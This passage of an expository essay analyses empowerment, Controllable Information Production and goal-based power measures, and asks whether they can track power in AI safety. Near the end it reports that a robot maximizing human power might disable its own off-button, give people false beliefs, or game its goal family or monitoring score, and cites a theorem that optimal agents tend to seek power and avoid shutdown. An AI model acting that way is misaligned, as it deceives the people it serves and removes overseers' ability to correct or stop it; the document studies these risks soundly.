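Their third machine was an acrobot, a double pendulum that resembles a gymnast on a high bar, with a motor only at the hips. It swung up into a handstand and balanced there. This is weaker evidence than the pendulum result, because one of the agent's three possible actions was a ready-made balancing controller. The agent still had to use empowerment to bring the acrobot close to the handstand, where that controller works, and then to select the controller often enough.

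These results depend on how much noise the experimenter adds, since too little leaves empowerment close to its maximum everywhere and too much hides the effects of the actions. Jung and colleagues found suitable noise levels for each machine by trial and error. Although the agent had no reward, the experimenters adjusted the empowerment score until it had the desired effect.

In another experiment, the agent began without a model of the pendulum and learned one from its own movements. It settled into steady behaviour after three episodes of 500 steps. A standard learning method with an explicit goal also had to discover where the reward was. It needed 23 to 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states, but performed somewhat better in the end.

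Jung and colleagues note that their method fails if someone wants the pendulum to stay at an oblique angle, because an empowerment maximizer will still take it to the top. They argue that the method suits survival tasks, in which most mistakes lead to states with few options. The agent reliably steers toward one outcome, but the machine's dynamics determine that outcome, and a user can't choose a different one.

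Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, used neural networks to learn the sensitivity matrix from observed movements, and even from images. They report that empowerment maximizers in earlier studies converged to unstable balance points in various systems. They call this an essential property of empowerment and use it to test whether an estimate of empowerment is good. The test is reasonable for machines like the pendulum, but it makes later successes weaker independent evidence that maximizing empowerment leads to balance, since researchers may reject estimates that don't.

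### Controllable Information Production

Empowerment requires a designer to choose which actions and which later readings to compare. *Controllable Information Production* (CIP; Shah and Tiomkin, 2026) proposes a score that avoids this choice. The score uses the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, the rate at which a system produces new, distinguishable trajectories. By Pesin's theorem, this rate is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, so it is one bit per step for the doubling map.

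The first version of the paper, from January 2026, defines the score as a gap between two such rates:

CIP = h(open loop) − h(closed loop)

The open-loop rate is how fast small deviations from a planned path grow if the agent continues with its planned actions, and the closed-loop rate is how fast they grow if the agent corrects them with the best linear feedback. Touchette and Lloyd had earlier compared how much the two kinds of control reduce entropy, but they did not make the difference an agent's goal.

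To compute the rates, Shah and Tiomkin work backwards from the end of the plan with two recursions:

Yₜ = C + JᵀYₜ₊₁J

Xₜ = C + (J + BK)ᵀXₜ₊₁(J + BK)

Here J is the matrix of slopes that multiplies a deviation at each step, B describes the effect of an action, K is the feedback rule, and C sets the penalty for a deviation. All four can change from step to step. Y is the total penalty for a deviation left uncorrected, and X is the total when the agent corrects it. As the number of planned steps T grows, (1/2T) log det Y₀ approaches the open-loop rate and (1/2T) log det X₀ approaches the closed-loop rate.

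Their main theorem is that the gap is never negative. The best feedback minimizes the total cost of deviations and corrections. Making no corrections is allowed, so the minimum total cost V cannot exceed Y. X leaves out the cost of the corrections, so it cannot exceed V. The growth rates must follow the same order. The proof works only for the best feedback, because other feedback, such as a badly trained neural network's, could make deviations grow faster.

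In the first version's experiments, a planner generated random sequences of actions, kept those with the highest CIP, generated similar ones, and carried out the first action of the resulting sequence before planning again. It swung up and balanced a single pendulum, a pole on a cart and a double pendulum. The double pendulum had the highest CIP and the single pendulum the lowest. The planner balanced the double pendulum at a slight angle instead of exactly upright, which Shah and Tiomkin interpret as a preference for the states that are most sensitive to disturbances.

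The revised paper uses four systems: the pole on a cart, the double pendulum, a triple pendulum and a model called Gibbon. For the last two, the planner maximizes CIP minus a penalty for the effort of its actions. The revision also checks the recursion on the Lorenz-96 weather model. With 100 variables, the recursion gives 25.70 for the sum of the positive exponents, and a standard method gives 25.69. The score can therefore be computed for much larger systems than the pendulums, although Shah and Tiomkin found that their original planner did not scale well to systems with many variables.

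### What the gap rewards

The revised paper defines CIP using the open-loop Lyapunov exponents. This changes the result only when the agent cannot control the chaos. If feedback can fully stabilize the system, the closed-loop rate is zero, so the gap equals the open-loop rate.

A single equation is enough to test them:

x′ = 2x + bu

where u is the action and b its strength. Without corrections, deviations double at every step, so the open-loop rate is 1 bit. If b is 1 and squared deviations and squared actions cost the same, the best feedback is u = −1.618x. The state then follows x′ = 0.382x, deviations die out, and the gap is 1 bit per step. If b is zero, the agent's actions have no effect. Deviations then double with or without feedback, and the gap is zero, but the open-loop rate is still 1 bit.

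Suppose a robot can switch on a chaotic machine that it cannot influence afterwards. A score based only on the open-loop exponents rewards the robot for switching the machine on, but the gap gives it no reason to do so. An empowerment maximizer would prefer to wait beside the switch, because when the machine starts affects the machine's later state. If the robot can choose among 20 starting times or not start the machine at all, and each option leads to a different reading, it has 4.4 bits of empowerment over the machine, which fall to zero once the machine is running.

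Over an unlimited horizon, the gap does not reflect how weak the actions are. If b is one millionth instead of 1, the best feedback still makes deviations die out, and the gap is still the full 1 bit per step. But the actions must be about 1.5 million times as large as the deviation, which a real motor may be unable to manage. A limited horizon partly corrects this. With the costs in the example, the gap almost disappears over a ten-step horizon, because such large actions are worthwhile only over about twenty steps or more. The feedback rule also responds to the exact state, so the gap measures what a fully informed controller could stabilize.

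### Attraction to noise

Another way to make an agent explore is to reward surprise, measured for example by how improbable its observations were under its own model. Such an agent may be drawn to anything that stays unpredictable. The doubling map, seen through the 256-cell sensor, gives 1 bit of surprise per step forever, and a screen of random pixels gives far more. Rewarding learning is safer, because the reward from the screen stops once the agent has learned that each new pixel is like a coin toss.

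Tiomkin and colleagues use the screen to explain how empowerment differs from a reward for varied futures. An agent that maximized only the entropy of its later states would try to stay in front of the screen. An agent that maximized empowerment would gain nothing from the screen unless it could control the pixels. This follows from the definition of empowerment. Tiomkin and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

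*Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani) extended the sensitivity-matrix calculation to noise whose strength depends on the state. Its subtitle presents the result as a motivation for avoiding unpredictable agents. The reasoning is that noise lowers capacity, so an empowerment maximizer tends to move away from places where its actions have noisier results.

Deterministic chaos is a different problem, because a calculation from the exact state does not include the unknown digits as noise. The table below compares five scores in four situations. The amplifier in the third row is the doubling map at step 20, for an agent that knows the starting point only to within 2⁻²⁰ and cannot observe the system again.

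| Situation | Surprise | Open-loop exponents | Open-loop and closed-loop gap | Empowerment from the exact state | Empowerment from what the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen of random pixels | High | Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Chaotic machine beyond the agent's influence | High | Positive | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Chaotic amplifier that the agent can kick but not steer | High | Positive | Positive | High | Zero |
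| Upright pendulum that the agent can see and correct | Low | Positive | Positive | High | High |

The open-loop exponents are positive for the machine, because small differences in its state grow, but not for the screen, where each new picture is independent of the last and earlier differences cannot grow. A score based on these exponents can therefore avoid rewarding random noise but still reward chaos that the agent cannot influence.

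Jung and colleagues' learning agent could be drawn to unpredictability indirectly, through a bonus meant to encourage exploration. Where its model was uncertain, the agent raised the empowerment score towards the highest possible value. In the pendulum experiment, the uncertainty soon fell as the model improved. If part of a system stayed hard to predict, the bonus could persist there and draw the agent back, even though noise does not increase empowerment itself.

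### Would a maximizer avoid chaos it cannot control?

Shah and Tiomkin say that their gap does not reward uncontrollable chaos, which is true of chaos the agent cannot affect at all. The pendulum experiments support a different claim, that maximizers find and hold unstable states they can control. A single pendulum with a constant torque isn't chaotic, only unstable at the top. The double pendulum can be chaotic, but its motor can stabilize it, and the simulation provides its exact state.

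Tiomkin and colleagues' half-second horizon also keeps the amplification small. Near the top of the single pendulum, deviations double just over twice in that time, whereas they double twenty times in the doubling-map example. The agent therefore never faces a trade-off between the size of its influence and its ability to direct it.

Suppose a robot can choose between two rooms. The first has a dial with 16 positions, which gives the robot 4 bits of empowerment. The second has the doubling map, which the robot can kick once and read after 20 steps. Empowerment computed from the exact state is 8 bits in the second room, so a robot that maximizes this score goes there, even though it can steer the map by 0 bits if it knows the starting point only to within 2⁻²⁰. A robot with the same knowledge that computes empowerment from what it knows chooses the dial. With an instrument accurate to 2⁻²⁶,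 the robot could steer the map by 6 bits, so the second room would be the better choice and both scores would be higher there.

Process noise can keep the first robot from making its mistake, but only if the designer includes the noise in the model. If random jolts as large as the kicks disturb the map at every step, even the exact-state score is close to zero after 20 steps. In a deterministic simulation of the same room, every small disturbance is part of the known state, so the amplifier looks fully controllable.

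Tiomkin and colleagues also ask whether maximizing empowerment could make a system unstable. They don't expect runaway behaviour, because they apply the method to agents with limited power, but leave the formal analysis for later. Limited power is a good safeguard for a pendulum, which a weak motor can move only gradually, but a poor one for a chaotic amplifier, where a kick of less than a millionth of the range is enough to change the whole outcome.

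## Can these measures stand in for power?

Researchers in AI safety want a measure of power so that they can notice when an AI system is gathering it and track how much people keep as they hand decisions over to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to expect AI systems to gather power. It proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most possible reward functions make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open, which generally means staying switched on. The theorem covers only agents that act optimally in finite worlds they can fully observe. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also raises the concern that AI systems may gather power, and adds that people may lose control through many transfers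 that each look unremarkable.

Both papers connect power with the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Empowerment is convenient because one can calculate it without listing any goals, but it doesn't reliably measure this ability. At step 20 of the doubling map, a person can have 8 bits of empowerment and still be unable to bring about any chosen cell. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that being able to achieve many goals requires influence, but that a person can have a great deal of influence without being able to achieve any goal.

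### From goals to influence

In their model, a robot assists a person for a fixed number of steps. The person has one goal, G, from N possible goals. The robot doesn't know which, and an observer considers all N equally likely. The person's and robot's actions produce a sequence of states, the trajectory ξ, which may or may not satisfy the goal.

The person's capability for a goal g, written C(g), is the probability that they would attain g if they pursued it. Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

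I_h = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is at least 1, and larger values give more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Someone who can attain k of the goals with certainty, and none of the others, has log₂ k bits of individual power.

Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal and the trajectory, or how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. The theorem puts it between a floor B, which depends on individual power, and two measures of influence:

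B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E

Here I(A → ξ) is the directed information from the person's actions to the states. E is the person's empowerment over the whole trajectory when their actions can depend on what they see.

To derive the floor, suppose that no trajectory satisfies two goals. An observer can then guess that the person wanted whichever goal the trajectory satisfied. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, so its average chance of being right is at least

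c = 2^(I_h) / N

A result called Fano's inequality limits how uncertain such an observer can still be. The observer lacks at most H(c) bits about whether the guess was right and, if it was wrong, at most log₂(N − 1) bits about which other goal was the true one. Subtracting both from the original uncertainty gives

B = log₂ N − H(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1)

or zero if c is below 1/N. With four goals and a success rate of 90 percent, B is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2.

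The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the states only through the person's actions. The ordinary data-processing inequality is not enough to prove this, because the actions also respond to the states. Suppose the states are pure noise, and the person's action merely reports whether the noise happened to match their goal. The states then contain no information about the goal, but for someone who has seen the action, the goal and the states depend on each other. Directed information handles this correctly, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that

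I(A → ξ) = I(G; ξ) + I(A → ξ | G)

The last term measures influence unrelated to the goal, such as the effect of random experimentation. It is zero when a person's goal and observations fully determine their actions.

The inequality on the right holds because empowerment is defined as the maximum over all ways of acting, and the person's actual way of acting is one of them.

Only the floor has to stay below empowerment. Individual power can exceed empowerment because it adds up chances of success that may depend little on which action the person chooses.

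### Influence over things nobody wants

Each quantity in the chain can be large while the ones before it are zero. In one counterexample by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the person is in a hub with doors to four rooms and a board with seven toggle switches. Each of the person's possible goals is to enter one of the rooms. At every step, they can try to enter a room, flip a toggle or wait. The robot decides whether the doors or the toggles work.

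If the toggles work and the doors don't, the person can flip one of the seven toggles or change nothing at each step, which gives eight distinguishable choices. Over three steps this allows 8³ = 512 trajectories, so empowerment is 9 bits. But the person wants to enter a room, and tries a door that does nothing. The trajectory is the same whichever of the four goals the person has, so goal revelation is zero, and no goal is attainable.

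If the doors work and the toggles don't, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps, or stay in the hub. That makes 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits of empowerment. Goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum for four goals, and the person can attain any of them with certainty.

A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore locks the doors and turns on the toggles. Its preference for doing so grows without limit as toggles or steps are added. Even if the person used the toggles to signal which room they want, the trajectory could carry at most 2 bits of information about the goal, and the doors would stay shut.

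The example is artificial, but the reason behind it is general. A person with N goals needs at most log₂ N bits of influence to pursue them. The number of ways to affect the details of a rich environment, however, can grow with every step. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that we care whether a room is clean but not where each speck of dust lies.

### An interface that reveals goals and defeats them

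Goal revelation avoids the mistake with the toggle board, but it can stay high even when a person can't achieve their goals. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and an interface achieves whichever one they pursue 90 percent of the time. The rest of the time, it fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. The trajectory reveals 0.9 bits about the goal, and the floor is 0.53 bits. If the interface is rewired so that pursuing either goal produces the other outcome, an observer who knows about the rewiring still learns 0.9 bits about what the person wanted. But the person never gets it, so the capabilities and the floor drop to zero.

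The same problem can arise with real devices. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, who noted that randomly reassigning the keys of an assistive interface doesn't change the information between a user's commands and what happens next. Reddy and colleagues also reward the interface when the user's commands depend closely on the situation, because they assume that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. A measure based on attainment detects the reassignment without that assumption.

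### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person chose one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to achieve their goal.

The chain held in all 50,000 states, as it must. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation in 57.8 percent of environments, and the state with the highest revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8 percent. Two random choices among 50 states would match 2 percent of the time, so these measures are clearly related. When their top states differed, the gap was often small. On average, the state with the highest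 floor had more revelation than about 96 percent of the states in its environment.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured agreement. It included no outcomes that nobody wanted and no scrambled goals, the two features that cause the failures in their counterexamples. The simulated person also knew exactly how likely each action was to lead to each outcome, which a person facing a chaotic amplifier usually doesn't know.

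### The chaotic amplifier in the chain

Suppose a person wants the doubling map's state to be in a particular one of the sensor's 256 cells at step 20, but knows the starting point only to within 2⁻²⁰. No kick then makes any one cell more likely than another, so they may use the same kick every time or choose one at random. Either way, the sensor's reading carries no information about which cell they wanted, and they reach that cell one time in 256.

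Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the term "aliasing" for different goals leading to the same behaviour. For example, if a hundred goals produce only two behaviours, the trajectory can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal. In the case discussed here, 256 goals produce a single behaviour.

The person might instead use a fixed kick for each goal. Suppose the cells are numbered from 0 to 255, and someone who wants cell g uses a kick of g × 2⁻²⁸. Let d be the number from 0 to 255 given by digits 21 to 28 of the starting point. After 20 steps the state is in cell g + d, counting from 0 again after 255. Each goal leads to a different cell, so anyone who knows the starting point and the final cell can work out what the person wanted. But unless d is zero, the person misses the cell they wanted by d places, and d varies with the starting point.

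The table gives the scores for an observer who knows the exact starting point. The chance of success is an average over goals and starting points.

| What the person does | Chance of success | Goal revelation, in bits | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the same kick for every goal | 1/256 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Kicks at random | 1/256 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Uses a favourite kick for each goal | 1/256 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
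| Works out the right kick from 28 known digits | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Like the toggle board, the amplifier combines high empowerment with low attainment, but the cause is different. The person at the toggle board already knows everything about it, and no further knowledge would open the doors. The person at the amplifier has a kick available for each of the 256 goals and lacks only the number d. If they knew d, they could subtract it and attain any of the goals for certain. An assistant could therefore help with the amplifier by supplying a measurement of d, whereas the toggle board would have to be rewired.

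### Power for people as they are

Heitzig and Potham (2026) introduce individual power in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Jobst Heitzig is also one of the three researchers who proved the chain. The paper proposes that AI systems protect and increase human power without having to learn what each person wants, because people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't fully reveal them. The paper's robot instead estimates, for each goal in a broad family, how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried.

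Whether these measures can stand in for power depends on the robot's model of how people behave. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) models a person who sometimes acts from habit and otherwise chooses imperfectly, with possibly mistaken beliefs about what others will do. Such a model can change a robot's decisions. An empowerment maximizer would offer a person as many options as possible, but Heitzig and Potham calculate that their robot would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 options. Beyond that, the person's mistakes would reduce their power more than the extra options would increase it.

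Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2. With this value, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, but a person who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two new outcomes, has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. If k goals are equally likely whatever the person does, individual power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. For the amplifier with an unknown start, this is −8 bits.

POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues propose, is also based on goals, but it assumes that the agent pursues every goal optimally. For a state s, it is

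POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The average is taken over a distribution of reward functions R, which represent the possible goals. V* is the largest total reward the agent can expect from s onward, with rewards t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose rewards are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent can only get the reward there. A state from which the agent can move to any one of k lasting outcomes at the next step has a POWER of k/(k + 1), the expected value of the best of k rewards.

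Turner and colleagues prefer this to empowerment partly because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of their examples, empowerment keeps alternating between two values as the number of steps grows. In another, two states have equal empowerment although one of them gives more control over the route to the final outcome. They concede that measuring capacity over whole trajectories might fix such cases, and the chain uses that kind of empowerment.

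In the doubling map, an optimal agent that sees the exact state always finds the right kick. If the cells at step 20 count as lasting outcomes and γ is close to 1, POWER is therefore 256/257, or about 0.996, the same as for a dial with 256 positions. The table compares the measures for people who know the starting point to different numbers of binary digits and use that knowledge optimally.

| Digits known | Steering, in bits | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 | Empowerment from the exact state | POWER |
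|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | −8 | 8 | 0.996 |
| 24 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.996 |
| 26 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 0.996 |
| 28 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.996 |

With ζ = 1, individual power equals the number of bits by which the person can steer. The measure is stricter with ζ = 2, where a person who knows 24 digits, and so can make any chosen cell 16 times more likely, scores no higher than someone who faces a single fixed outcome.

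The negative score in the first row is harder to defend. Someone who only watches a fair roulette wheel with 256 numbers would also get −8 bits, so the score doesn't show whether the person has any influence. The score also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If the only goals were the upper and lower halves of the range, the same ignorant person would score −1 bit.

Turner and colleagues note that assuming optimal play can give surprising results. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore also define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent actually knows. In their example, an agent can reach five final states, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. With evenly spread rewards, the agent's POWER is 1/2 if it acts at random,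 3/4 if it can find the three easy states and 5/6 if it can find all five. By this definition, the person who knows only 20 digits of the doubling map's starting value has a POWER of 1/2, the same as at a dead end.

The assumption about how people act therefore matters most for the amplifier, and naming goals is not enough. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a fully rational person making a single choice, individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as high as empowerment if every outcome is a goal. A robot that assumes people know the exact state would also give the amplifier 8 bits on this measure.

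### What the repairs cost

There are several ways to bring an influence score closer to power. The table shows which of the three failures each one detects.

| Repair | Toggle board | Scrambled interface | Amplifier with unknown start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the sensor to what matters | Yes | No | No |
| Use only what the person knows | No | Only if they know it may be scrambled | Yes |
| Name goals and assume optimal play | Yes | No, an optimal player would compensate | No |
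| Name goals and model how the person acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The smallest change is to restrict the sensor. Shah and colleagues' formula for empowerment does this with a matrix that selects the parts of the state the agent cares about controlling. If the sensor reports only which room the person is in, empowerment at the toggle board drops from 9 bits to zero. But somebody has to decide what matters, which brings back part of the judgement that a goal-free measure was meant to avoid. Shah and colleagues say that the choice affects behaviour. In earlier work, simulated agents that tried to keep many different views open to them formed an aligned flock. Shah and colleagues' agents, which maximized empowerment, split into two bands moving in opposite directions, though the two methods also differed in other ways. For the amplifier, a coarser sensor lowers the score but not to zero. A sensor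 that reports only "storm" or "no storm" still gives 1 bit if the calculation uses the exact state.

Calculating empowerment from only what the person knows solves the amplifier's problem, because empowerment then matches steering. It also lets an assistant identify what information the person is missing. Salge and colleagues define an optimal context as the smallest description of the world that gives an agent its full empowerment. For the doubling map at step 20, the optimal context is the 8-bit number d, even though the full state has infinitely many digits.

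It is hard to find out what a person knows. Salge and colleagues note that an agent's own estimate of its empowerment can be wrong if its model of the world is wrong. A user who believes that a scrambled interface works normally would calculate 0.9 bits of empowerment but attain none. Knowing the state is also not enough when the right action is hard to work out, as when a chess player sees the whole board but can't find the winning move.

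Naming goals and modelling behaviour deals with all three failures, but it requires the most information and gives the measurer the most freedom. Heitzig and Potham warn that the family of goals can distort the result, for example if it lists many variants of some goals and few of others. They suggest that treating every possible state as a goal could avoid this choice. On the toggle board, doing so repeats the original mistake. In three steps a person can produce 64 toggle patterns, which would count as 6 bits of individual power, while working doors would give access to only five locations, or 2.32 bits.

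A robot that maximizes individual power may also benefit from errors in its own assumptions. Heitzig and Potham mention the danger that its models of the world and of human behaviour could be convenient but inaccurate, a form of wishful thinking. They expect that their robot might sometimes give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. They also expect that it would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot could game the choice of goal family. They don't claim that any of their three measures is a safe objective.

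For monitoring, they offer something less demanding. It needs records of what people wanted and whether they got it, but no model of what they would have done with other goals. Let P be the share of interactions in which people attain the goal they pursue, and let K be the average number of goals that each interaction satisfies, intended or not. A randomly chosen goal would then be satisfied with probability K/N. Goal revelation is at least

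P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

This also works when goals overlap. People who face an unpredictable amplifier attain their goals only as often as they would by chance, so the result is zero. But the result is above zero if people attain their goals less often than chance, as with the scrambled interface, so it is also necessary to check that P is higher than K/N. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the result only to monitor a system, because training a system to raise its own score would corrupt the measurement.

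### The case for leaving goals out

These difficulties are the best argument for goal-free empowerment. Salge and colleagues give the example of owning a corkscrew. Most people would immediately say it is better to have one, even with no bottle to open and without imagining how their life would go with and without it. Empowerment is meant to capture the value of being prepared for goals that nobody has listed, including future ones. Researchers can also use it to compare an agent before and after a change to its body or sensors, when a list of goals written for the old body might no longer apply. Shah and colleagues add that rewards designed for particular tasks are hard to specify and tend to produce brittle behaviour.

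Maximizing empowerment also has drawbacks. The pendulum agent would ignore a user who wanted the pendulum at an oblique angle. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a study in which an assistant that maximized one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 percent of the environments tested. Shah and colleagues coupled two simulated agents that each maximized their own empowerment. The agents cooperated when they were equally strong, but one came to dominate when they were not.

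The chain shows how a goal-free score can still be useful. Empowerment sets an upper limit on what people can attain, as long as it covers everything their goals depend on. If someone's empowerment is 1 bit, the floor is at most 1 bit, so their average chance of attaining one of 256 separate goals is at most about 22 percent. Very low empowerment is therefore good evidence that a person has lost power, but high empowerment is no evidence that they still have it.

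Empowerment computed from the exact state assumes that an AI system knows everything it could use, so it is more likely to overstate the system's power than to miss it. That is the safer error if the system might be gathering power. In a chaotic environment, however, almost everything that moves would score high, including a butterfly, so a high score would be of little use as a warning.
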